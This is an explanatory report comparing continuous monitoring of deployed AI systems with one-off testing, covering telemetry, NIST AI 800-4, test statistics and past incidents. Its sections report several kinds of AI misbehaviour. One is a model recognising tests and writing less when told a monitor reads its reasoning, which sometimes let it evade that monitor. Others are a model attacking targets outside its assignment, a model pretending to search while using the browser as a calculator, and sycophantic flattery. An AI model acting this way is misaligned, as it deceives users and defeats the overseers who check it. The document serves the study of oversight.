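# Continuous monitoring of AI systems compared with point-in-time testing: health metrics, dashboards and incident tickets

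## Background: what changes after an AI system is released

Continuous monitoring of an AI system means measuring it repeatedly or without interruption while people use it, with someone responsible for acting on the results. It complements point-in-time testing, which evaluates one fixed version of a system on a chosen set of inputs and describes it as of the test date. Developers run these tests before release. Monitoring begins when the system enters production, the live setting in which real users or real tasks depend on it. From then on, many people can change how the system behaves, including some outside the organisation that runs it, and most can do so without changing the underlying AI model.

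### The model and the system around it

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, defines a machine-learning model as a mathematical function that learns patterns from data during training and then makes predictions about new data. A large language model, the kind used in chatbots, is a function that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights. People who call a model "unchanged" usually mean that its weights are the same.

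The model is one component of a larger system. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, precede each user's message. Retrieval software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Filters, often small models themselves, block or flag some inputs and outputs. Tools are programs that the model's output can trigger, for instance to look up a record or make a payment, and a system that takes actions through tools is an agent. The system runs on servers with specialised processors (GPUs), and routing software decides which server handles each request. Often one organisation, the supplier, trains the model and rents out access to it through an application programming interface (API), while another, the deployer, builds the rest of the system and offers it to users.

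### One request through a bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant that answers a million requests a day, or just under twelve a second on average. The assistant reads account records and can issue refunds, so it is an agent. The bank rents the model from a supplier and runs everything else. A customer writes that a hotel has charged her twice and asks for her money back.

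| Step | What happens | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank's app checks the customer's login and gives the request an identification number | Number, time, app version |
| 2 | A filter scores the message for abuse or attempted manipulation | Score, filter version |
| 3 | Retrieval software fetches the bank's refund rules | Documents fetched, their versions |
| 4 | The bank sends instructions, rules and message to the model, which returns a request for the account-lookup tool | Model name, settings, tokens used, duration |
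| 5 | The account service returns the recent transactions | Permission used, records read, any error |
| 6 | The model receives the transactions and returns a proposed refund of $180 | As in step 4, plus the proposed action |
| 7 | The refund service compares the amount with the assistant's limit and pays | Amount, limit in force, outcome |
| 8 | The model produces a reply to the customer | As in step 4 |
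| 9 | A second filter scores the reply and the app displays it | Score, total time |

Telemetry is the data the running system records about itself, shown in the right-hand column. If every request took this nine-step path, the bank would store nine million step records a day. A trace links all nine records for one request, using the identification number from step 1. Without that link, each record can look normal even when the request as a whole has gone wrong. For example, step 7 on its own shows a refund that went through within the limit. An engineer needs the trace to see that step 3 had fetched last year's refund rules.

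Naveed and colleagues describe a simpler basic design, in which a monitor captures the machine-learning component's inputs and predictions, calculates metrics from them and looks for departures from expected behaviour. This suits a spam filter, whose only product is its prediction. At the bank, private records open in step 5 and money moves in step 7. Both happen outside the model, so a monitor that checked only the model's text would miss the most important events. In steps 4, 6 and 8, the bank also knows only the name of the model it requested, not which server answered or what software that server was running.

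### What changes while the weights stay fixed

The bank controls much of this. Its staff can reword the instructions, change a default setting such as how long the model works on a problem before answering, adjust a filter's threshold, connect a new tool or raise the refund limit from $200 to $500. They can also edit the refund rules in the document store. A policy officer who corrects a web page may not know that the assistant retrieves it, and the edit involves no software release. Such changes can matter even when the underlying model service is steady. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding product in March and April 2026 to changes in a default setting, the system prompt and the handling of conversation history, with the API unaffected.

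Suppliers can make more kinds of changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves money), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), reinforcement learning and changes to the system prompt. Only changes to the system prompt leave the weights untouched, but a customer who sees the same model name on the invoice cannot tell whether the weights have changed.

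Suppliers differ in whether they change a model while keeping its name. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and releases each new version under a new ID, although shorter aliases for some older models point to the most recent dated version. Google moves its "latest" aliases to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 without changing its name. A bank that wants to keep running the version it tested should therefore request a fixed version, though the supplier may eventually retire it.

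Even when a customer stays on a fixed version of a model, the provider can change the software around it. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 has several examples. On 3 February, the company reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers the model can process, and told customers that some results might improve. On 29 May, it changed a default so that, for most customers, cached prompts previously held only in memory now last 24 hours. None of these changes would break the bank's assistant, but the bank's privacy staff would surely want to know about the change to cached prompts. The entries describe all three changes as already made.

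Routing and hardware can also affect a model's output, though more subtly. Cloud platforms that resell Claude models offer several endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. What Anthropic calls global endpoints route requests dynamically to maximise availability, while regional endpoints keep data within one geographic area. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also run on different GPUs. As a result, the same weights give slightly different token probabilities for the same question.

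Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to look for changes that suppliers had not disclosed. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at 10 providers, asked for one token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. For each endpoint, they compared consecutive runs of 24 hourly samples. To exclude ordinary fluctuation, they flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

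Nobody outside the providers knows what caused these changes, because the method cannot distinguish new hardware from a new model. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the team could reach through one large gateway. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The researchers found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, compared with about six expected at the average rate. A deployer's exposure to unannounced changes seems to depend heavily on which provider it uses.

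Some changes come from neither party and happen without any engineer changing the software. Customers may learn what the assistant can do and begin to ask for it, a storm may strand thousands of travellers who all dispute the same airline's charges, or fraudsters may find a wording that works. Researchers use the word drift for a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if the bank extends its refund window from 60 days to 90, the correct answer to a customer's question on day 75 changes even though the question and the software are the same.

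### Where the practice came from

Continuous monitoring took shape in information security, which had a similar problem because an administrator could misconfigure a computer system the day after an inspector approved it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a six-step framework in which agencies categorise a system, select, implement and assess its security controls, authorise it to operate and then monitor it. *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (Radack, 2011) describes the last step as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" here means often enough to support those decisions, so a weekly check can qualify if the risk changes slowly.

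Until 2013, US agencies renewed each system's security authorisation every three years. In a White House budget office memorandum, *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems*, Burwell (2013) told them to replace this "static, point-in-time" process with ongoing authorisation and to send security data to a shared federal dashboard. The first monitoring products covered hardware and software inventories, configuration settings and known vulnerabilities, all of which a scanner can check against a list. This security model transfers only partly to AI systems, mainly because no comparable list exists for a chatbot's free-text answers.

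AI monitoring also draws on software engineering. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) date the rise of DevOps to about 2008. DevOps joins software development with operations and builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program. MLOps later extended this approach to machine-learning systems, but Rao and colleagues caution that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. The field's strengths reflect this origin. Naveed and colleagues found more mature methods for tracking model performance and drift than for tracking responsible use.

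### NIST AI 800-4 and its six categories

NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, is the fullest official attempt so far to map the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, published it in March 2026. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, which includes a trial on a small share of customers. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, "potentially continuous", including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This is broader than continuous monitoring as defined above, because it includes a single field study and does not require anyone to be responsible for acting on the results. The report covers AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, but not economic trends or the spread of AI through society.

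The team began in April 2025 with 23 papers. Staff drafted a set of categories, asked three language models to propose their own from the papers' abstracts, and used those proposals to revise the draft. They held three online workshops, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of an AI consortium that NIST runs. (These figures add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250, and the acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers published by June 2025.

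The result is a record of what practitioners worry about and doesn't measure how often systems fail. The team did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The cutoff for papers also predates much of the recent experience with agents. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Information security has had an answer to that question since 2011, which suggests that little of the older field's vocabulary has reached people who work on AI.

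The bank can sort its metrics into four groups. Health covers whether the service runs and answers well, safety covers harmful answers and unauthorised actions, privacy covers personal data, and access covers who or what may open which records and tools. The groups follow how a company divides responsibility among its teams, and they do not correspond one-to-one with the six categories in NIST AI 800-4.

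| NIST category | Its guiding question | What the bank would track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Health: acceptable answers, drift |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Health: response times, errors |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Health and safety, in part: complaints, needless refusals |
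| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Safety: manipulated refunds. Access: stolen credentials |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Privacy: exposed personal data. Access: excess permissions |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Nothing |

The fit is inexact in places, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories overlap. Privacy has no category of its own and appears in their findings mostly as an obstacle, because the logs that reveal a fault may also contain personal information, as the bank's traces certainly would. Compliance covers much more than privacy and access, since legal duties can apply to any metric in the table.

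Human factors lose the most detail when they are turned into metrics. A complaint count, for example, captures little of what workshop participants wanted to know: how people change their behaviour after long use of a system, and who the users are (children or doctors, for instance), since that affects how serious a failure would be.

Large-scale impacts are left out entirely because the bank's telemetry cannot reveal them. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who study incident databases and ask how a reporting system can capture a harm that thousands of people share but that may be invisible in any one case. If the assistant's explanations led 10,000 customers each to give up a valid $5 claim, they would lose $50,000 in total, but every trace would show a prompt, polite and apparently successful conversation.

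## What a one-off test shows and what monitoring adds

A complete test result includes the system version, the inputs, the scoring rule, the number of failures and the date. For the bank's assistant, the version covers the model, the system prompt, the refund rules, the filters and the tool permissions. The result might be that on 2 March this configuration gave 4 unacceptable answers to 3,000 test questions, as judged by two reviewers. That result will remain true of 2 March, but it may not describe the assistant in June.

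Continuous monitoring must check the copy of the system that customers depend on, and someone must have a duty to read the results. A nightly run of test questions on a development server therefore does not count, and neither does a dashboard that nobody is assigned to read, however often it refreshes.

### From the release test to live measurement

The bank can check its assistant in six ways, which differ mainly in when they run and whose requests they use.

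| Method | Timing | Inputs | What it can catch | Cost | Customers already exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release test | Once, before launch | Chosen by testers | Faults the testers thought to look for | Moderate, once | None |
| Retest after a change | Before a known change goes live | The old set plus new cases | Damage from that change | Low per change | None |
| Scheduled retest | Weekly or quarterly | A chosen set | Unannounced changes, some time later | Low to moderate per run | Everyone served since the fault began |
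| Canary release | First days of a new version | Real requests from a small share of traffic | Common faults | Low, plus a fast way back | The canary group |
| Production probe | Every few minutes | A few questions with known good answers | Outages and large changes | Very low | Those served since the last good probe |
| Live measurement | All the time | Real requests, all or a sample | Whatever customers run into and the metrics recognise | High: storage, reviewers, privacy protection | Everyone served until someone responds |

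A bank can't retest in response to a change it doesn't know about, such as the unannounced supplier changes that Chauvin and colleagues looked for. A scheduled retest may eventually catch such a change, but customers are unprotected until then. If the bank retests every 90 days and a fault begins on a random day, the fault runs for 45 days on average, even if the test is certain to catch it. A probe that runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, will quickly detect that the assistant cannot reach the account service, but it reveals little about the quality of a million different answers.

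For a canary release, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt, monitoring delays, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if user satisfaction falls. At the bank, 5% is 50,000 requests a day. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would produce about 100 bad answers in two days, enough to notice if the metrics can detect them. A fault that affects one in 100,000 would produce one on average, and 37% of such trials would contain none. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations. Selecting the first group also limits exposure, but its requests may not resemble those of other users.

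Some teams run a shadow trial before the canary, in which the new version receives copies of live requests but customers never see its answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) lists such trials among the last steps before a health product's release. Shadow trials are harder to run with agents. A shadow assistant with a working refund tool would pay customers twice, so the bank would have to simulate the tool's replies. Replaying stored requests raises the same problem, and the store also omits work that the system rejected before it entered the queue (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

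### The case for monitoring

The argument for monitoring rests on four premises: a test covers one version of a system and a chosen set of inputs, the system and its inputs later change, tests of practical size miss rare failures, and some models can tell a test from real use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released updates that passed their tests and then failed in use, so there is little doubt that monitoring is needed. But the evidence is stronger for some of the premises than for others.

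An AI system can change between a test and its release to customers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that let users get around its safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so its result describes the safeguards as they were before OpenAI's changes.

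An AI system's inputs change as people change how they use it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that clinicians and the public adapt their questions as they gain experience with a model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, found that its fairness measures changed over time, and lists software updates and changes in applicants, staff habits and the labour market as possible causes.

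*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own data to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four releases in the GPT-5 series. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. The largest jumps still came with new models, and edits to the system prompt may explain some of the variation between releases. Even so, a developer that measured only at each release would have missed much of the variation.

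### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank runs *n* independent tests, drawn at random from the requests the assistant will really receive, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million daily requests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out any rate below the bound. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the bank would need three million clean tests.

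Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to eight public test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur works for a security vendor, but the arithmetic is standard and shows the strengths of testing as well as its limits. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such requests would pass the whole set only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against failures that common. It is very little evidence against rarer failures, because a model that fails on 0.1% of requests would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails on 0.01% would pass 95% of the time.

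The tests must also be independent, which they rarely are. If the bank's team writes 300 questions and paraphrases each one ten ways, the ten versions tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. The bound rises to about 0.19%, or 1,900 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where grouping is strong.

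Unrepresentative tests are a worse problem because the bound then does not apply to live traffic. Suppose 2% of the bank's requests concern joint accounts and the assistant gets a tenth of them wrong, but the test set contains only single accounts. Every test may pass, whether the bank runs 3,000 or three million, yet the assistant will fail 2,000 times a day in production, twice the supposed upper limit.

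Kaur found signs of such a mismatch. Prompts from two public safety benchmarks were more similar to each other (0.18 on a word-based similarity scale) than to 9,089 real chatbot queries from ordinary use (0.057). The benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

### Tests built from real traffic

One remedy is to draw the tests from production. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour in these replies. Among categories whose rate later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, in the categories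 where both applied. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments. These differences can be large for agents, because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. In a separate coding trial, a second model simulated the tools. When it had the original conversation, the matching code and records of past tool replies, a judge model picked the resulting transcripts as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

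Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as it was for the previous model. The forecasts did better mainly where rates changed. Both methods also needed records of live use, since the forecasts drew on past conversations and the assumption of no change drew on past rates. A good release test of this kind therefore depends on having monitored the previous model.

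### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

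The clues that a model is being tested are often crude. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from live conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

Such experiments measure what a model can do when asked, but nobody asks in an ordinary test, so evaluators look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. These percentages are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing about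 it. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, given the awareness it saw, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason.

It is less clear that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or deleting such remarks had at most small effects on the answers.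 *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied behaviour in depth in only one model.

Some of the evidence for awareness may be an artefact. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, responded overwhelmingly to the layout of benchmark questions. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57% when the company excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so voiced awareness did not explain the improvement.

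Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by AISI, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment and often reasoned that the environment might be fake. AISI did not yet know whether the model attacks only fake targets. If it does, the result overstates the danger.

A clean result on an obvious test should therefore count for less, but nobody can yet say how much less. The bank can make its tests and probes harder to spot by including misspellings, odd amounts and plausible customer names.

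### Where testing does better

Live measurement records a failure only after it has happened. If someone talks the assistant into an undeserved $180 refund, an alert may prevent the next one, but the bank has already paid the first. That is tolerable for most of the bank's errors, because it can reverse a payment or apologise, but not for a leaked account history.

Monitoring also covers only what users try. Logs don't show an ability that nobody has yet exploited, so six months without incidents may mean only that no capable attacker has tried. Automated monitors also miss many of the failures that do occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The recognition problem affects monitoring too. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra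 that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only the reasoning.

Testers can create risky situations deliberately and compare how a model acts under different instructions, which logs of well-behaved customers would not show. In AISI's exercises, other models simulated every tool and network reply, so GPT-6 Astra could plant malicious code in an open-source project without affecting a real one. It acted outside its permitted bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

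A skilled attempt can also provide as much evidence as thousands of routine questions. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, an organised effort to make a model misbehave, that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the unsafe model fails on one fixed question in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000, a tester would need about 4,400 clean answers to learn as much. These figures are illustrative. A failed campaign is hard to interpret without knowing how often the laboratory's campaigns succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and few laboratories report this.

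Finally, a test can stop a bad release, while monitoring can at best shorten the time it stays in use. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model of Astra's class must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. The company also tightened its security controls before launching Astra, after judging that the model might reach OpenAI's highest category of cyber capability.

### Three hard cases

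The first case is a rare catastrophic ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about one in ten. At the bank's volume, the failure would occur every ten days on average, so monitoring would eventually detect it, but only after it had happened.

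Researchers are trying to predict such events from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour. The largest of those probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a model's rare misbehaviour. No earlier training method beat sampling until examples turn up and then fine-tuning the model on them, which takes a great deal of sampling when examples are very rare. Deliberate attempts to provoke the ability remain the better tool, because a single reproducible success proves that the ability exists, however rarely it appears in normal use.

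Monitoring is better at detecting a slow loss of quality. Suppose the share of acceptable answers falls from 97% to 96% over ten weeks. If the bank tests 500 fresh questions at the start and another 500 at the end, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point fall can't be distinguished from chance variation. If reviewers instead grade 1,000 live answers every day, the difference between the first and last weeks has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect the fall.

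At two minutes an answer, grading enough answers for that precision takes 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full-time reviewers. Some answers also have no ground truth to grade against until much later, if ever. Rao and colleagues list missing reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works as intended. Repeating the same 500 questions instead removes some of the noise, but it cannot reveal a decline caused by new kinds of question.

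A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can monitor it as closely as any other model, and no supplier can change the weights without the bank's knowledge. The developer that published the weights cannot monitor such copies, because they run on other people's machines and send back no telemetry. Others can also fine-tune a copy until the original safety tests no longer describe it. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can correct the next version and warn people about this one, but it cannot switch off a copy. Its last chance to prevent harm comes before publication, so the tests at that point matter far more than they would for a hosted model, and they should include attempts to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

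### How often to test and measure

Experts have not agreed on how often to re-evaluate AI systems. Rao and colleagues record open questions about what should trigger a re-evaluation, whether the schedule should follow the calendar or events, and when a developer may stop re-evaluating an old model. Sidhu and colleagues favour matching the frequency to the risk, which is sensible but does not specify how frequent re-evaluation should be.

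The bank can set an initial testing interval based on the harm it is willing to accept. If a fault causes *h* failures a day and the bank checks every *T* days with a test that always catches it, the expected number of failures before detection is *hT*/2. If a plausible fault causes 100 wrong refunds a day and the bank can tolerate 500, *T* is 10 days. A test that catches the fault only half the time would need to run much more often. For a fault that exposes account records, the tolerance is close to zero, so no test schedule is frequent enough.

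*R-BED* (2026) proposes a way to combine the methods. It separates calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges to the controls and monitors, and reassessment after particular events. Each approval has an expiry date and lists the conditions that would invalidate it and the monitoring that would detect them, so nobody has to rerun every test all the time. *R-BED* presents the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring effort as a hypothesis, and has not yet shown that the method catches more failures than a simple schedule.

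Outside evaluators face the same choice on a larger scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that assessors should work inside leading AI companies continuously, just as the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant and a US banking regulator keeps a permanent presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. It acknowledges that this ties up staff, creates security risks for the host and may erode the assessors' independence. It also says that periodic reviews could do nearly as well where a company's internal systems change slowly, though such cases will probably be uncommon.

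For the bank, sensible triggers for retesting would include a new model version, an edited system prompt, a rewritten refund policy, a new tool, a higher refund limit, a newly published attack and any unexplained movement in a live metric. The last of these matters most for changes that nobody announced. If complaints double overnight, live measurement alone cannot show whether the assistant got worse or the questions got harder. Rerunning the March test with the same 3,000 questions can help. If the score drops sharply, the assistant probably got worse, but if it is unchanged, investigators can look at what customers have started to ask.

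## Model updates that passed their tests and failed in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes in which updates passed their checks and then made a product worse. Of the seven faults involved, one was in a retrained model, three were in the software that serves models to customers, and three were in a coding product built around a model.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025

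OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

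The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

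The combined update did well on offline evaluations, which use test questions instead of live users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no required test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

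OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the release, as the article implies, OpenAI released the model even though its own staff had correctly identified the problem.

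Users complained at once. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

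OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs, August to September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and sells access through its own API and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that its engineers introduced into this serving system in August 2025.

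From 5 August, routing software sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. The bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

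Those averages don't show how unevenly the failures were spread. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose the bank's million daily requests form 100,000 conversations of ten requests each, and 0.8% of requests reach the wrong server. With random routing, about 7,700 conversations would contain a bad answer, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, the overall failure rate would be the same, but 800 conversations would get only bad answers and the other 99,200 would be normal. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message misrouted.

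The second bug was a faulty setting that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes an early notice from Anthropic that a software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. The dates match those of the second bug, and if it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

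The third bug had a longer history. Before choosing the next token, the serving software has to find the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token of all, and added a workaround. In August, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. (Anthropic dates this change to both 25 and 26 August.)

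Anthropic's usual checks before a full release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted step may still lead to a correct final answer. The evaluation scores also varied too much by chance for a small decline to stand out.

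Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked examples they could use to reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) first mentions the routing bug in a notice dated 9 September, 35 days after the bug began and five days after the first fix. A business customer relying on that page in August would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic was at fault.

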